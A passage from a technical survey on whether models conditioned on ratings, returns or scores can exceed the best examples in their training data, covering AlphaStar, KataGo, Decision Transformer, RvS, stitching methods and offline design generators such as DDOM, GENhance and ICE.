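The networks in the fifth row averaged 3,699 on the public ladder, which allows a rough comparison. The agent in the first row is 165 Elo points weaker, so it should score about 28% against them, equivalent to a gap of about 330 points in Blizzard's formula. That would put it near 3,400 on the ladder, slightly below the weakest players in its data, even though it was given the label for the strongest. The estimate is loose because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in cycles, which a single rating can't represent.

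Fine-tuning the network on games won by top players added 105 Elo points. It should have changed little if a high rating label had already made the network play like those players. Some of the gain may come from using only won games, or from training for longer, but the label evidently hadn't brought out everything the network could learn from the data about strong play.

Discarding the weaker players' games does not work either. When Mathieu and colleagues trained only on games by players rated above 6000, the win rate against the bot fell from 84% to 65%, because this removed about 98% of the data. Rating labels are meant to avoid that loss by letting the network learn the basics from everyone and still play like the best players, but in StarCraft II this worked only partly.

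The researchers attribute the limit to imitation itself. They write that even with the rating as an input, a cloned agent learns a "smoothed version" of all the players in the data. They also trained an agent with the game's result as a label, then always set the label to a win. It played no differently and seemed to ignore the label. One likely reason is that matchmaking pairs players of similar strength. The result is then weak evidence of how good any particular action was, since the loser of a professional game would easily beat the winner of a game between beginners.

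Mathieu and colleagues published no results for lower rating settings, so it is unclear whether the level of play rises with the label and then flattens, or hardly depends on the label.

### What reinforcement learning added

Vinyals and colleagues then trained AlphaStar's imitation networks for another 44 days by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's weights as it plays so that it wins more games. The agents played against a league of current and earlier agents, including some trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses. A penalty kept the agents' choices close to those of the imitation networks.

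| Race | MMR after imitation and fine-tuning | MMR after reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |

These final agents outranked 99.8% of human players, but none reached the rating of about 6,336 held by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project. Reinforcement learning therefore took AlphaStar to about the top of human play but not beyond it.

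Imitation still mattered a lot. In a simplified test on one map with one race, agents that learned without human data reached only 149 on an internal scale, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1540 for reinforcement learning with full use of the human data. The imitation network could build armies and follow plans that an untrained agent would almost never discover by chance, but it couldn't carry them out well enough to win at the level of the people it had learned from.

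The final agents had the same type of network as the imitation agents, saw the same partial view of the map and used no search during play. This type of network could therefore play at a rating of about 6,000, and the imitation agents were weaker because of what they had learned. Leela-CF supports the same conclusion in chess, since it played well in a single pass after learning from something better than human moves.

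### KataGo at 9 dan

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Amateur ranks start at about 20 kyu for near-beginners and count down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 9 dan. KataGo is an open-source Go program that became superhuman through self-play and search. In 2024 its developers added a second network that predicts human moves. The announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* describes how users can set a rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan or ask for the style of professionals in a given year, as far back as 1800.

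In an example from KataGo's release notes, an early version of the network predicts that a 20-kyu player will simply follow the opponent's last stone. At 1 dan it favours moves that make good local shape, and at 9 dan its first choice is a precise attack on a weak point, which analysis confirmed as one of the best moves on the board. The example shows that the rank label changes the network's first choice in a sensible direction, but one position chosen for display can't establish a level of play.

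The developers compare the network's output without search to a strong player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for calculating ahead). They warn that its predictions will be less accurate for high-dan players. Allie showed much the same weakness at 2500. The release notes give no measured playing strength for any rank and no advice about requests outside the range.

With search, however, KataGo's developers describe a 9-dan configuration in a later release as "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman)" while keeping some human style. They published no match results with that description. Even if it is accurate, the label would not explain the strength, because this configuration combines the human network with KataGo's ordinary search, which relies on what the program learned from self-play. Allie's search used only forecasts learned from human games, so its success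 at 2500 is better evidence of what human data can support. If KataGo does play better than any human in this configuration, it also misses the requested 9-dan level, by being too strong.

Other researchers have had to assume a rating. *VideoWorld* (2025) tested a Go-playing model on a small 9×9 board against versions of KataGo set to 1, 5 and 9 dan, and fixed the 9-dan version's Elo rating at 2700 because that is a standard figure for human 9-dan players. If that version actually plays 300 points below 2700, every rating in the tournament is 300 points too high.

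The most relevant recent measurements are of how well models predict human moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) trained pairs of models to correct the predictions of KataGo's human network. Both models in a pair were trained on the same data, but only one was also given KataGo's search results for the candidate moves. If players calculate something that the human network misses, the search results should help predict their moves.

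| Players | Change in prediction error when search results are added |
|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | 0.12% worse |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 0.04% better |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 1.82% better |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.22% better |

The differences for amateurs are close to zero, so the network seems to capture most of what strong amateurs work out, or at least most of what this search could add. For professionals, the search results helped even though the correcting models had far fewer moves to learn from. The gains were similar before and after strong Go programs appeared, which suggests that the models were not just detecting moves that professionals had memorised from computers.

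Accuracy in predicting moves is as poor a guide to strength in Go as in chess, so it does not show that KataGo's human network plays at 7 dan without search. Measuring the network's strength when it is given the 9 dan label would take a few hundred games on a Go server, with and without search, and no such measurement seems to have been published.

### Long games, hidden information and look-ahead

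The StarCraft shortfall looks much larger than the one in chess, and the length of the games could explain part of it. Mathieu and colleagues put an average game at about 11 minutes and 15,000 time steps. After they removed the steps on which the player did nothing, about a twelfth remained, or some 1,250 decisions per player. Suppose an imitation network makes one serious extra mistake per thousand decisions. Its chance of getting through $n$ decisions without one is

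$$(1 - 0.001)^n$$

This is 96% for 40 moves of chess, 89% for 120 moves of Go and 29% for 1,250 decisions in StarCraft. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a single StarCraft action usually matters less than a chess move. But in StarCraft, as in chess, an early mistake can lead to situations that are rare in strong players' games, such as an odd army or a weak economy. Reinforcement learning addresses this directly, because the agent practises from the situations its own mistakes create.

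Hidden information should make imitation harder too. A top player may build a defence because of something a scout saw two minutes earlier. For a network with no memory of the scouting report, similar positions are followed by different actions in the training data, and it can only learn the average. But removing the memory used in the 2019 agent raised the imitation agent's win rate against the built-in bot from 70% to 84%. A different type of memory reached 89%, but only after twice as much training. The bot may not punish poor scouting as a person would, so this isn't strong evidence that memory is unimportant.

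Hidden information had a clearer effect on judging who is ahead. During reinforcement learning, Vinyals and colleagues let the part of the system that forecasts the result see both sides of the game. In a test, the average win rate was 82% with the extra information and 22% without it. A search judging future positions from one player's view would face the same difficulty.

That may be one reason why search helped less in StarCraft than in chess. In StarCraft, it added 153 Elo points to the imitation agent, compared with 392 for Allie's adaptive search against 2500-rated players. The StarCraft search also had to predict how the game would continue with a learned model, whereas a chess program can apply the rules exactly. Each StarCraft action has seven parts, such as what to do, with which units and where, and the search improved only two.

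When the researchers trained a new network on the actions chosen by search and then searched again, the agent played worse than after the first round of search. They think the search had started to favour actions that were rare in the data and whose value the network overestimated.

In chess, Carlson found that the benefit of search results for predicting moves grew with rating, from 2.3% at 2800–2900 to 9.6% above 3000. To study human play, he first removed accounts that belonged to chess programs or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Those accounts had supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000. A model trained on unfiltered games could therefore learn to play like an engine at its highest rating labels, and a tester who believed the data were human would mistake this for extrapolation.

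## Agents asked for a higher score than any recorded

The conditioning label in chess, Go and StarCraft II describes a player, while the one in reinforcement learning describes a single episode, such as one play of a video game or one run by a simulated robot. This label is the return, the total reward the agent collected in the episode, and a program can calculate it without anyone rating the player. Researchers have requested returns above the highest in the training data and measured what the agent achieved, an experiment that seems to be missing for chess.

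### How return-conditioned learning works

The method belongs to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything out for itself. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, start by labelling each recorded action with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step until the episode ends at step $T$:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

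If the three actions of a short episode earned rewards of 2, 0 and 3, their labels are 5, 3 and 3.

A network then learns to predict each recorded action from the label and the state (the agent's current situation). Decision Transformer uses the same type of network as a language model. Its input is the sequence of the last 20 to 50 steps, each made up of the return-to-go, the state and the action. As in Allie's training, the correct prediction is whatever the recorded agent did, good or bad.

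To run the trained agent, a user enters a target return. The network chooses an action, the environment gives a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step. An agent with a target of 5 that earns 2 on its first action has a target of 3 for the second.

Asking for a high score within the training range can turn poor data into good behaviour. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. Random agents succeeded 3.1% of the time, while Decision Transformer, trained on 10,000 random episodes, succeeded 94.6% of the time. But a network trained on only the successful episodes, with no score label, reached 95.1%. The label seems to have worked by picking out the few hundred successes.

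The results on simulated robots are similar. Across eight datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while a model trained to imitate only the top tenth of the data averaged 56.7.

Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return over a wide range. On every task, it correlated strongly with the return the model achieved, and the two matched almost perfectly in the video game Pong and for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers requested returns above the highest in the data and concluded that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

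### Two ways to feed in the return

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler method by Emmons and colleagues. RvS uses a plain feedforward network whose only inputs are the current state and the average reward per step that the agent still has to earn.

On recordings of the Walker robot that contained mostly low returns, RvS performed best with a target near the highest recorded return. Its performance dropped sharply at higher targets, while Decision Transformer's did not. On two better Walker datasets, both methods maintained their performance at targets above the highest recorded return.

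The researchers attribute this to Decision Transformer receiving the return as a separate item in its sequence. Its attention layers, which control how much each item contributes, can give an unfamiliar return little weight, so the model can still predict sensible actions from the states. RvS cannot do this because it mixes the return with the state from the first layer. To test the explanation, the researchers built a version of Decision Transformer that joins the return and the state into one item. Its performance followed the target closely, then fell quickly once the target left the training range.

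This is good evidence that how the return enters the network matters, but it doesn't prove that attention is the reason. Decision Transformer also rescales each item to a standard size, which limits the influence of a very large return. If the modified version rescaled the joined item, a large return would have shrunk the signal from the state, and that alone could have harmed its play.

The form of the label may also have hurt RvS. Suppose the best recorded episode earned 3,000 points in 1,000 steps, and a user asks for 4,000. The agent earns 3 points per step, as the best episode did:

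| Steps completed | Points still to earn | Average per remaining step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 5 |
| 900 | 1,300 | 13 |
| 999 | 1,003 | 1,003 |

In Decision Transformer, the problem in the third column would appear only as a constant excess of 1,000 points. In RvS, the label would start a third too high and end hundreds of times too high. However, the modified Decision Transformer also used the sum rather than the average and still failed, so the averaging can't be the whole explanation.

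Decision Transformer's performance stayed level, which is closer to saturation than to ignoring the requested return. If it ignored the return completely, it should revert to the average behaviour in the data. The recent history may help keep performance level, since Chen and colleagues suggest that it lets the network identify which policy, or way of choosing actions, produced the recorded steps. An agent that has started well may therefore continue to imitate a good policy even when the return has little influence.

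For every dataset, Nguyen and colleagues then set the target to an expert's return, which is often far above the best recorded return. The "medium" data come from an agent about a third as good as an expert, and the "replay" data from such an agent's earlier training. The table gives scores on the same expert scale, averaged over ten runs, with and without the researchers' remedy.

| Robot and data | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with remedy |
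|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 56.6 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Hopper, replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |

RvS collapsed on HalfCheetah and Decision Transformer did not, but RvS did much better on the Hopper replay data. On the Walker replay data, RvS fell from a higher peak to about the same score as Decision Transformer, which seems to have stayed roughly level. A method whose score stays level when given a high target therefore does not necessarily score well.

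### Teaching the network what to do with impossible requests

The remedy has two parts. The first draws high-return episodes more often during training, so that the network learns more about the top of the range. It sorts the episodes into 20 bins by return and weights each bin $b$ by

$$\frac{f_b}{f_b + 0.01}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar{r}_b - r_{\max}|}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $f_b$ is the share of episodes in the bin, $\bar{r}_b$ is their average return and $r_{\max}$ is the best return in the data. The researchers set $\kappa$ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. A bin whose average is one such gap below the best has its weight multiplied by about 0.37, and one three gaps below by 0.05.

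Weighting alone did not stop RvS from failing when asked for returns above the maximum. The second part takes episodes from the top 5%, raises their return labels by a random amount to at least the dataset's maximum, and trains the network to produce the same actions that were recorded. With the researchers' settings, if the best recorded return is 3,200, an episode that earned 3,000 would get labels from 3,200 to about 6,660. The network then has training examples for a request of 5,000, all from the top 5% of episodes. The designer therefore builds in saturation by choosing how the network should respond to impossible requests.

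A simpler option is to replace any target above the range with the highest recorded return. Nguyen and colleagues found that this didn't always give the best result for RvS. On the medium Walker data, a target of 0.8 times the maximum worked better. Finding the best target for each dataset requires trial runs, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

The researchers say their remedy still allows extrapolation. When they asked RvS with the remedy for five times the best recorded return in the Atari games Seaquest and Qbert, it earned returns "much higher" than the best in the data. It scored 1.4 in Seaquest and 19.1 in Qbert, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer.

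However, the return label may have had little to do with this. When Chen and colleagues trained their network without return labels, on data from the same source, it scored 2.1 in Seaquest and 17.3 in Qbert. If a score of 1.4 beats the best recorded episode in Seaquest, 2.1 should beat it too. Plain imitation may have averaged out the recorded agents' errors, as it did for ChessFormer 1000.

This also weakens the original evidence for extrapolation. Decision Transformer scored 2.5 in Seaquest, only 0.4 more than the network without a label, and the scores varied by 0.3 to 0.4 between runs. The correlation in the target sweep suggests that the return label affected its play, but the clearest reported case of extrapolation comes from a game in which every version was extremely weak. Beating the best recorded episode in Seaquest is much easier than beating the best human chess players.

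### What has to be in the data

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a perfect learner would do with unlimited data. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of recorded agents that chose action $a$ in state $s$, and let $g$ be the requested return. The learned policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

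Requesting a return makes an action more probable if that return followed the action more often than it occurred overall. If the return never occurred, both frequencies are zero and their ratio is undefined, so even unlimited data don't determine how the agent will respond. The same is true when a model is asked to play at a chess rating that no player has.

For requests within the data, the researchers prove a guarantee under three conditions. A share of at least $\alpha$ of the episodes must achieve the requested return from each starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, which means that the same action in the same state has the same outcome except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. Finally, the program must reduce the target by each reward, as Decision Transformer does. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, the average shortfall from the request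 is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With episodes of 10 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if one episode in ten reaches the target. If only one in a thousand does, the limit is about 100 points, which guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and the shortfall disappears as long as $\alpha$ is above zero, but $\alpha$ is zero for any request above the training range.

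High returns can also be so rare that no realistic dataset contains them. In one of the researchers' examples, the first action determines which of two routes the agent takes. The better route offers 1 point per step, but the recorded agents seldom take the action that earns it. The worse route offers half a point per step, and they earn it often. The probability of scoring $k$ points is proportional to $0.1^k$ on the better route and $0.25^k$ on the worse one. Among episodes that total 3 points, the worse route is about 16 times as common as the better one, so an agent asked for 3 points is more likely to choose the worse route.

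Only a request for more than $H/2$ points would rule out the worse route. Returns that high occur in at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$, or one in ten billion for episodes of $H = 20$ steps. The recorded agents' choices are the only source of randomness in this environment. Methods based on dynamic programming, which estimate the value of each action from single steps and then combine the estimates, don't need data that include a whole successful episode.

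Brandfonbrener and colleagues produced a similar failure with neural networks. A simulated object earned 1 point per step in a central goal area and lost 1 point per step in a ring around it. The recordings were random walks, which spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so few or none had a positive return. Neither Decision Transformer nor RvS learned to get a positive return. Both did well when the researchers removed the ring and made the reward rise gradually towards the goal.

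### Combining the good parts of two episodes

An agent could in principle beat every recorded episode by joining the good start of one to the good finish of another, which researchers call stitching. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give a tiny example of why return labels don't reliably achieve this. An episode has two steps, and at each step the agent chooses action A, which pays 0, or action B, which pays 1. The data contain two episodes:

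| Episode | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, labelled 1 | B, labelled 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B, labelled 1 | A, labelled 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to choose B twice and earn 2, and the data show both actions at both steps. At the first step, though, A and B each appear once, both labeled 1. Zhou and colleagues assume that a network given an unfamiliar label falls back on a mixture of what it has seen in the same state. Under that assumption, a network asked for 2 would choose its first action at random from A and B.

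Suppose the network also uses the nearest label at the second step and ignores its history. If it chose B first, its target is now 1, which the data pair with B, so it chooses B again and earns 2 in total. If it chose A first, its target is still 2 and the nearest label is 1, so it chooses B and earns 1 in total. The average is 1.5, which is better than either recorded episode but below the requested 2. A network that uses its history could do worse, because the only recorded episode that began with B continued with A.

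The fallback is an assumption, though Kang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other networks. Linear extrapolation would not help at the first step either, because a single label value gives no trend to extend. Chess ratings do provide a trend, since a network can learn how the choice between two moves changes from 1200 to 2400.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a result that needs no assumption about fallback. The training examples contain states, actions and returns-to-go, but not the individual rewards. In a second game, A gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while B gives 0 and then 1. Together, an agent that always chooses A and one that always chooses B produce exactly the same labelled steps as the table. But the best first action is B in the original game and A in the second. A learner that sees one labelled step at a time can't distinguish the two games,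 so it must fall short of the best possible score in at least one of them.

A maze experiment shows the same limit. Half of the recorded episodes reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half followed the start of a shortcut but stopped before the goal. The best recorded return was 71.8. Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, while a method that Zhou and colleagues designed to stitch parts of episodes together averaged 91.5. Their method got past the recorded maximum by first extending the training range. It learns to simulate the environment, generates new episodes and trains on those whose predicted return is higher than any recorded.

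In three robot-arm tasks, some recordings showed only the first half of the job, such as opening a drawer, and others only the second. Decision Transformer never completed any of them, while the stitching method succeeded in 48% to 68% of attempts.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace the problem to subtracting rewards from one fixed target. If the target has to match a recorded episode from start to finish, the agent can do no better than the best recorded episode. They instead set the target at every step to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state.

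In the two-step example, this makes the first target 1, so the first action is still random. The second target is also 1, whatever happened before, so the agent always finishes with B. It earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1 if it started with a target of 1 and subtracted each reward. To find the best first action, it would have to look further ahead. Liu and colleagues prove that a multi-step version of their method can find the best policy that the data support. They also report that their method outperformed RvS and Decision Transformer in experiments. However, every target it uses comes from the data, so the agent is never asked for a return above the training range.

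### When a high return was only luck

A chess rating averages over many games, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A return comes from one episode and may reflect luck more than skill. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always pays 5 or a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average. If the recorded agents chose each action half the time, the formula gives this probability of gambling when someone asks for 10:

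$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

Every recorded 10 came from a gamble, so the agent always gambles when asked for 10. Its average return is 1, but a request for 5 would have made it choose the safe action every time. More data would not help, because the network has already learned correctly what agents did before they earned 10.

The request for 10 only matches the highest score in the training data. A network that continued the trend to 12 would also gamble. The result would look like exaggeration, since the highest-scoring episodes stand out for the agent's willingness to take bad bets.

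Sometimes no target return will make an agent reliably choose the best action. In a case from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added, the only possible returns are success and failure. A good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, but the recorded agents choose the good action only 10% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for successes in 9% of all episodes. An agent asked for success chooses the two actions equally often and succeeds half the time, although it would succeed 90% of the time if it always chose the good action.

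One correction replaces each recorded return with the average return expected after that action. The safe action keeps its label of 5 and every gamble gets a label of 1, so a request for 5 selects the safe action. Liu and colleagues describe an existing method, QDT, that relabels the data with such estimates, although they discuss it as an aid to stitching. The drawback is having to estimate the averages first, usually with the dynamic programming that return-conditioned learning was meant to avoid.

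Brandfonbrener and colleagues also cite three 2022 papers that raise the problem of luck and propose changes to the algorithm. One, by Yang and colleagues, describes its aim as "separating what you can control from what you cannot". Aiming for the highest recorded return, as Liu and colleagues do, would not solve the problem by itself. In this example that return is 10, so the agent would still gamble.

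Relabelling with averages also lowers the highest label in the training data. In the example, that label is now 5, so a request for 10 no longer selects the gamble, but it is now outside the training range.

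## Designs asked to score above the best known example

Engineers and chemists often have a fixed set of designs with measured scores and want one that scores higher than all of them. Researchers call this offline design optimisation when new measurements are too expensive to make during the search. A program uses the recorded designs to propose a limited number of new ones, which an independent scorer then measures. Luck matters less here than it does for an agent's return, because someone can measure the same design again.

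A conditional generator learns which designs go with each score, and the user asks it for a design with a high score. Many other programs instead learn to predict a design's score and then search for the design with the highest prediction.

### Asking for the best score in the data

In *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023) built DDOM, a diffusion model that generates designs for a requested score. They weighted the training designs with almost the same formula that Nguyen and colleagues used for their agents' episodes. The network still learns from poor designs, but errors on good ones count for more. The weighting raised DDOM's score on one robot task from 0.888 to 0.960, but made almost no difference on three of the six tasks.

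DDOM requests the highest score in its training data, because nobody knows the score of the best possible design, which would be the ideal request. It uses guidance to strengthen the effect of this requested score, proposes 256 designs, and is evaluated on the best one. The table gives results on Design-Bench, a standard set of tasks, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores in a larger dataset that the model never sees.

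| Task | What the model designs | Best in the data | Best of DDOM's 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | A material that superconducts at a high temperature | 0.399 | 0.560 |
| Ant | A robot's body | 0.565 | 0.957 |
| D'Kitty | A robot's body | 0.884 | 0.926 |
| TFBind8 | A DNA sequence of 8 letters that binds to a protein | 0.439 | 0.971 |
| TFBind10 | The same, with 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.688 |
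| ChEMBL | A drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.633 |

DDOM beat the best recorded design on every task. For superconductors, the critical temperature rose from 74 to about 104 kelvin.

Some of these gains are easier to achieve than they look. The TFBind8 data contain about half of the 65,536 possible DNA sequences of 8 letters. If that is the lower-scoring half, as the low maximum suggests, a single random sequence would have about an even chance of beating everything in the data. The small gain on ChEMBL is also weak evidence of improvement. *Diffusion-BBO* (2024) found that the task's scorer gives noticeably different results for the same design, and left the task out for that reason.

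Counting only the best of 256 designs also raises the score a lot. Suppose a model's superconductors average 70 kelvin, below the best in the data, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 256 would typically be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, or 98 kelvin. That is a success for an engineer who needs one good material, but the model's average is still below the best in the data.

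The exact labels may not matter much either. When Krishnamoorthy and colleagues added noise as large as the best score to the superconductor labels, DDOM's best design still reached 79 kelvin.

### Where the gains stop

DDOM's main results include no requests for scores above those in the data, but Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested such requests separately on Branin, a simple mathematical function of two variables. They removed the top tenth of the designs, trained DDOM on the rest and requested a range of scores. Some of the generated designs beat every design left in the data. But the average and best scores among the 256 generated designs both peaked when the requested score was about equal to the highest remaining score, although better designs existed.

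On the superconductor task, the average score likewise followed the requested score closely up to about the best score in the data, then tapered off. The researchers still saw a fairly high correlation between the two at very large requests, so the average may have kept rising slowly. Based on this sweep of requested scores, they chose to request the dataset's maximum. On both tasks, the average nearly leveled off, but the best designs still scored above any in the data because the model's output varies.

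### Holding back the best examples

A researcher can also remove the best examples from a dataset, train a model on the rest and ask it for examples like those removed. Chan, Madani and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation*, using movie reviews labelled on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the harder version of their test, they removed every positive review.

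Their model, GENhance, converts a review into a list of numbers and learns to use one of them to rank reviews by sentiment, instead of taking a score as its label. To produce a more positive review, the researchers converted a neutral one into numbers, raised that number slightly and had the model turn the list back into text. They generated 25,000 reviews this way and used GENhance to rank them. A separate classifier, trained on all five kinds of review, evaluated the results. The table compares GENhance with a generator that has no such control and relies on a separate network to rank its reviews.

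| Top-ranked reviews kept | Positive, no control | Positive, GENhance | Strongly positive, no control | Strongly positive, GENhance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 92% | 8% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 65.1% | 87.7% | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| 10,000 | 23.8% | 76.3% | 3.1% | 15.3% |

Much of the success near the top of the ranking comes from selection, since even the generator without control produced mostly positive reviews there. GENhance's advantage is clearest among the top 10,000. Keeping only the top 100 did not raise the share of strongly positive reviews, probably because neither ranking network's training data included a positive review.

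Three people also compared GENhance's reviews with real ones in pairs. They judged GENhance's review more positive than a neutral training review in 70% of pairs and less positive in 18%. The result was nearly even against the mildly positive reviews that the researchers had removed (more positive in 45% of pairs, less positive in 48%), but the real reviews were more fluent.

The sentiment result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears, because GENhance started from a language model already trained on a large amount of other text. That text presumably included plenty of praise, even though the training reviews contained none. Sentiment is also an easy test because exaggeration counts as success, as it did with the "smiling" label for faces.

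Proteins are a stricter test, because adding more of what stable proteins have in common may not make a protein more stable. Chan and colleagues used a program called FoldX to estimate the stability of 250,000 variants of ACE2, a human protein, and trained GENhance on them. This time they kept the most stable variants in the training data and asked for new ones that would be more stable than any of them. By FoldX's estimate, 77 of GENhance's top 100 were, compared with 3 for the generator without control. The researchers did not make the proteins in a laboratory to check these estimates.

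### Repeating a small improvement

Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, avoid unfamiliar score labels by asking only for "more" or "less". Their method, ICE, works in three steps:

1. A language model replaces part of a training example, and a scorer rates the old and new versions. The scorer has learned only from the training range.
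2. If the two ratings are close, the pair becomes training data for an editor, with a tag that indicates whether the change raised or lowered the score.
3. The trained editor starts from an existing example and applies the same tag ten times.

The instruction at every step therefore resembles ones in the training data, while the text gradually moves away from that data. This works only if the changes that improve an average example also improve a very good one. In chess, for example, checking for undefended pieces helps a 1000-rated player a lot but doesn't improve the play of a 2600-rated player, who already does it.

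ICE was tested on restaurant and business reviews rated from 1 to 5 stars, but trained only on those rated from 2 to 4. It was then asked for reviews that would score above 4.5 or below 1.5, as judged by a model trained on the full range. Another generator was trained to take the desired score as a label and reach it in one step.

| Method | Scorer chooses among outputs | Success inside the range | Success outside the range |
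|---|---|---|---|
| Score label, one step | No | 77.3% | 21.5% |
| ICE, ten edits | No | 94.7% | 37.6% |
| ICE, ten edits | Yes | 92.1% | 61.0% |
| Untrained edits, ten rounds | Yes | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| GENhance, best of 50 | Yes | 90.8% | 38.7% |
| GENhance, best of 100 | Yes | 95.4% | 55.0% |

Outside the training range, ten edits with a scorer succeeded almost three times as often as a single step with a label. However, the comparison favors the edits, because Padmakumar and colleagues trained the one-step generator on the same pairs as ICE, and the two ratings in each pair differed by less than 0.4 stars. A request to turn a three-star review into a 4.5-star one therefore required both an unfamiliar score and a much larger change than any in the generator's training data.

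The scorer also accounts for much of the gap, since ICE without it succeeded only 37.6% of the time. More attempts help too, raising GENhance's success rate outside the range from 4.4% with one attempt to 55% with the best of 100. A comparison with untrained edits, in which a language model fills in random gaps and the same scorer picks the best result, best isolates the effect of ICE's training. Training the editor nearly doubled the success rate, from 32.4% to 61.0%. The researchers did not report how well the label-based generator would do if it took several small steps.

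They also tested ICE on ACE2, this time holding back the most stable variants. FoldX measures stability as a change in energy from the natural protein, so the natural protein scores 0 and lower scores are better. The training data stopped at −4. Starting from 0, the share of ICE's variants that scored below −5 was 0.1% after two edits, 4.2% after five and 36% after ten. Only 1.9% scored below −7. In the same test, 15.9% of GENhance's variants scored below −5 and 0.9% below −7. *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains* (2025) later reported better results on the same task than the methods it compared against.

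ICE's scorer could not measure how far the variants had gone beyond its training range. Its average rating levelled off near −3.5, at the edge of that range, after six edits and was still −3.57 after ten, when FoldX gave an average of −4.66. The scorer could still help choose between variants, but anyone who used it to measure the delivered level would have concluded that ICE had not left the range.

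The method did much worse on AAV, a virus protein used in gene therapy. The natural protein scores 0 for fitness, and all the training examples scored below that, so any improvement on it would fall outside the training range. After ten edits with the scorer, 22.3% of the variants beat the natural protein, compared with 6.4% for untrained edits. But the average variant scored −1.04, worse than the protein it started from, although every edit had carried the tag for improvement. The scorer was also less reliable here. Its correlation with measured fitness fell from 0.82 on the training data to 0.34 on the higher-scoring examples. Another trained network scored the variants in this test, so the 22.3% is an estimate.

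### The gain from a higher target and the cost of leaving the data

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, worked out mathematically how far a higher request can help. They assume that real designs occupy a small part of the space of all possible designs, as working proteins do among all sequences of amino acids. Each design $x$ consists of $D$ numbers, but the real ones lie on a flat surface with only $d$ dimensions. The score is

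$$f(x) = g(x_{\parallel}) - h(x_{\perp})$$

where $g$ rises in a straight line along one direction within the surface and $h$ is a penalty for leaving it. If a user requests a score of $a$, the average shortfall is at most the sum of three errors:

$$a - \mathbb{E}[f(x)] \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_1 + \mathcal{E}_2 + \mathcal{E}_3$$

$\mathcal{E}_1$ comes from estimating the score function with limited data, $\mathcal{E}_2$ from the generator's mistakes within the surface, and $\mathcal{E}_3$ from designs that leave the surface. In a special case, with $n$ unlabelled training designs, the researchers show that $\mathcal{E}_2$ grows in proportion to

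$$n^{-1/6}\, a \,\max(a, d)$$

For requests below about $d$, this cost rises in proportion to the request. Above that, it rises with the square of the request and eventually outweighs the gain. As an invented example, ignore the other two errors, set $d$ to 16 and let the cost be $0.02\,a\max(a,16)$. The guaranteed average score is then:

| Requested score | 10 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
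| Guaranteed score | 6.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 8 | 0 |

The best request in this example is 25, and asking for 50 guarantees nothing. Because the penalty scales with the number of designs to the power of −1/6, halving it takes 64 times as many designs. That would move the best request to 50 and raise the guaranteed score to 25. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real model could do better.

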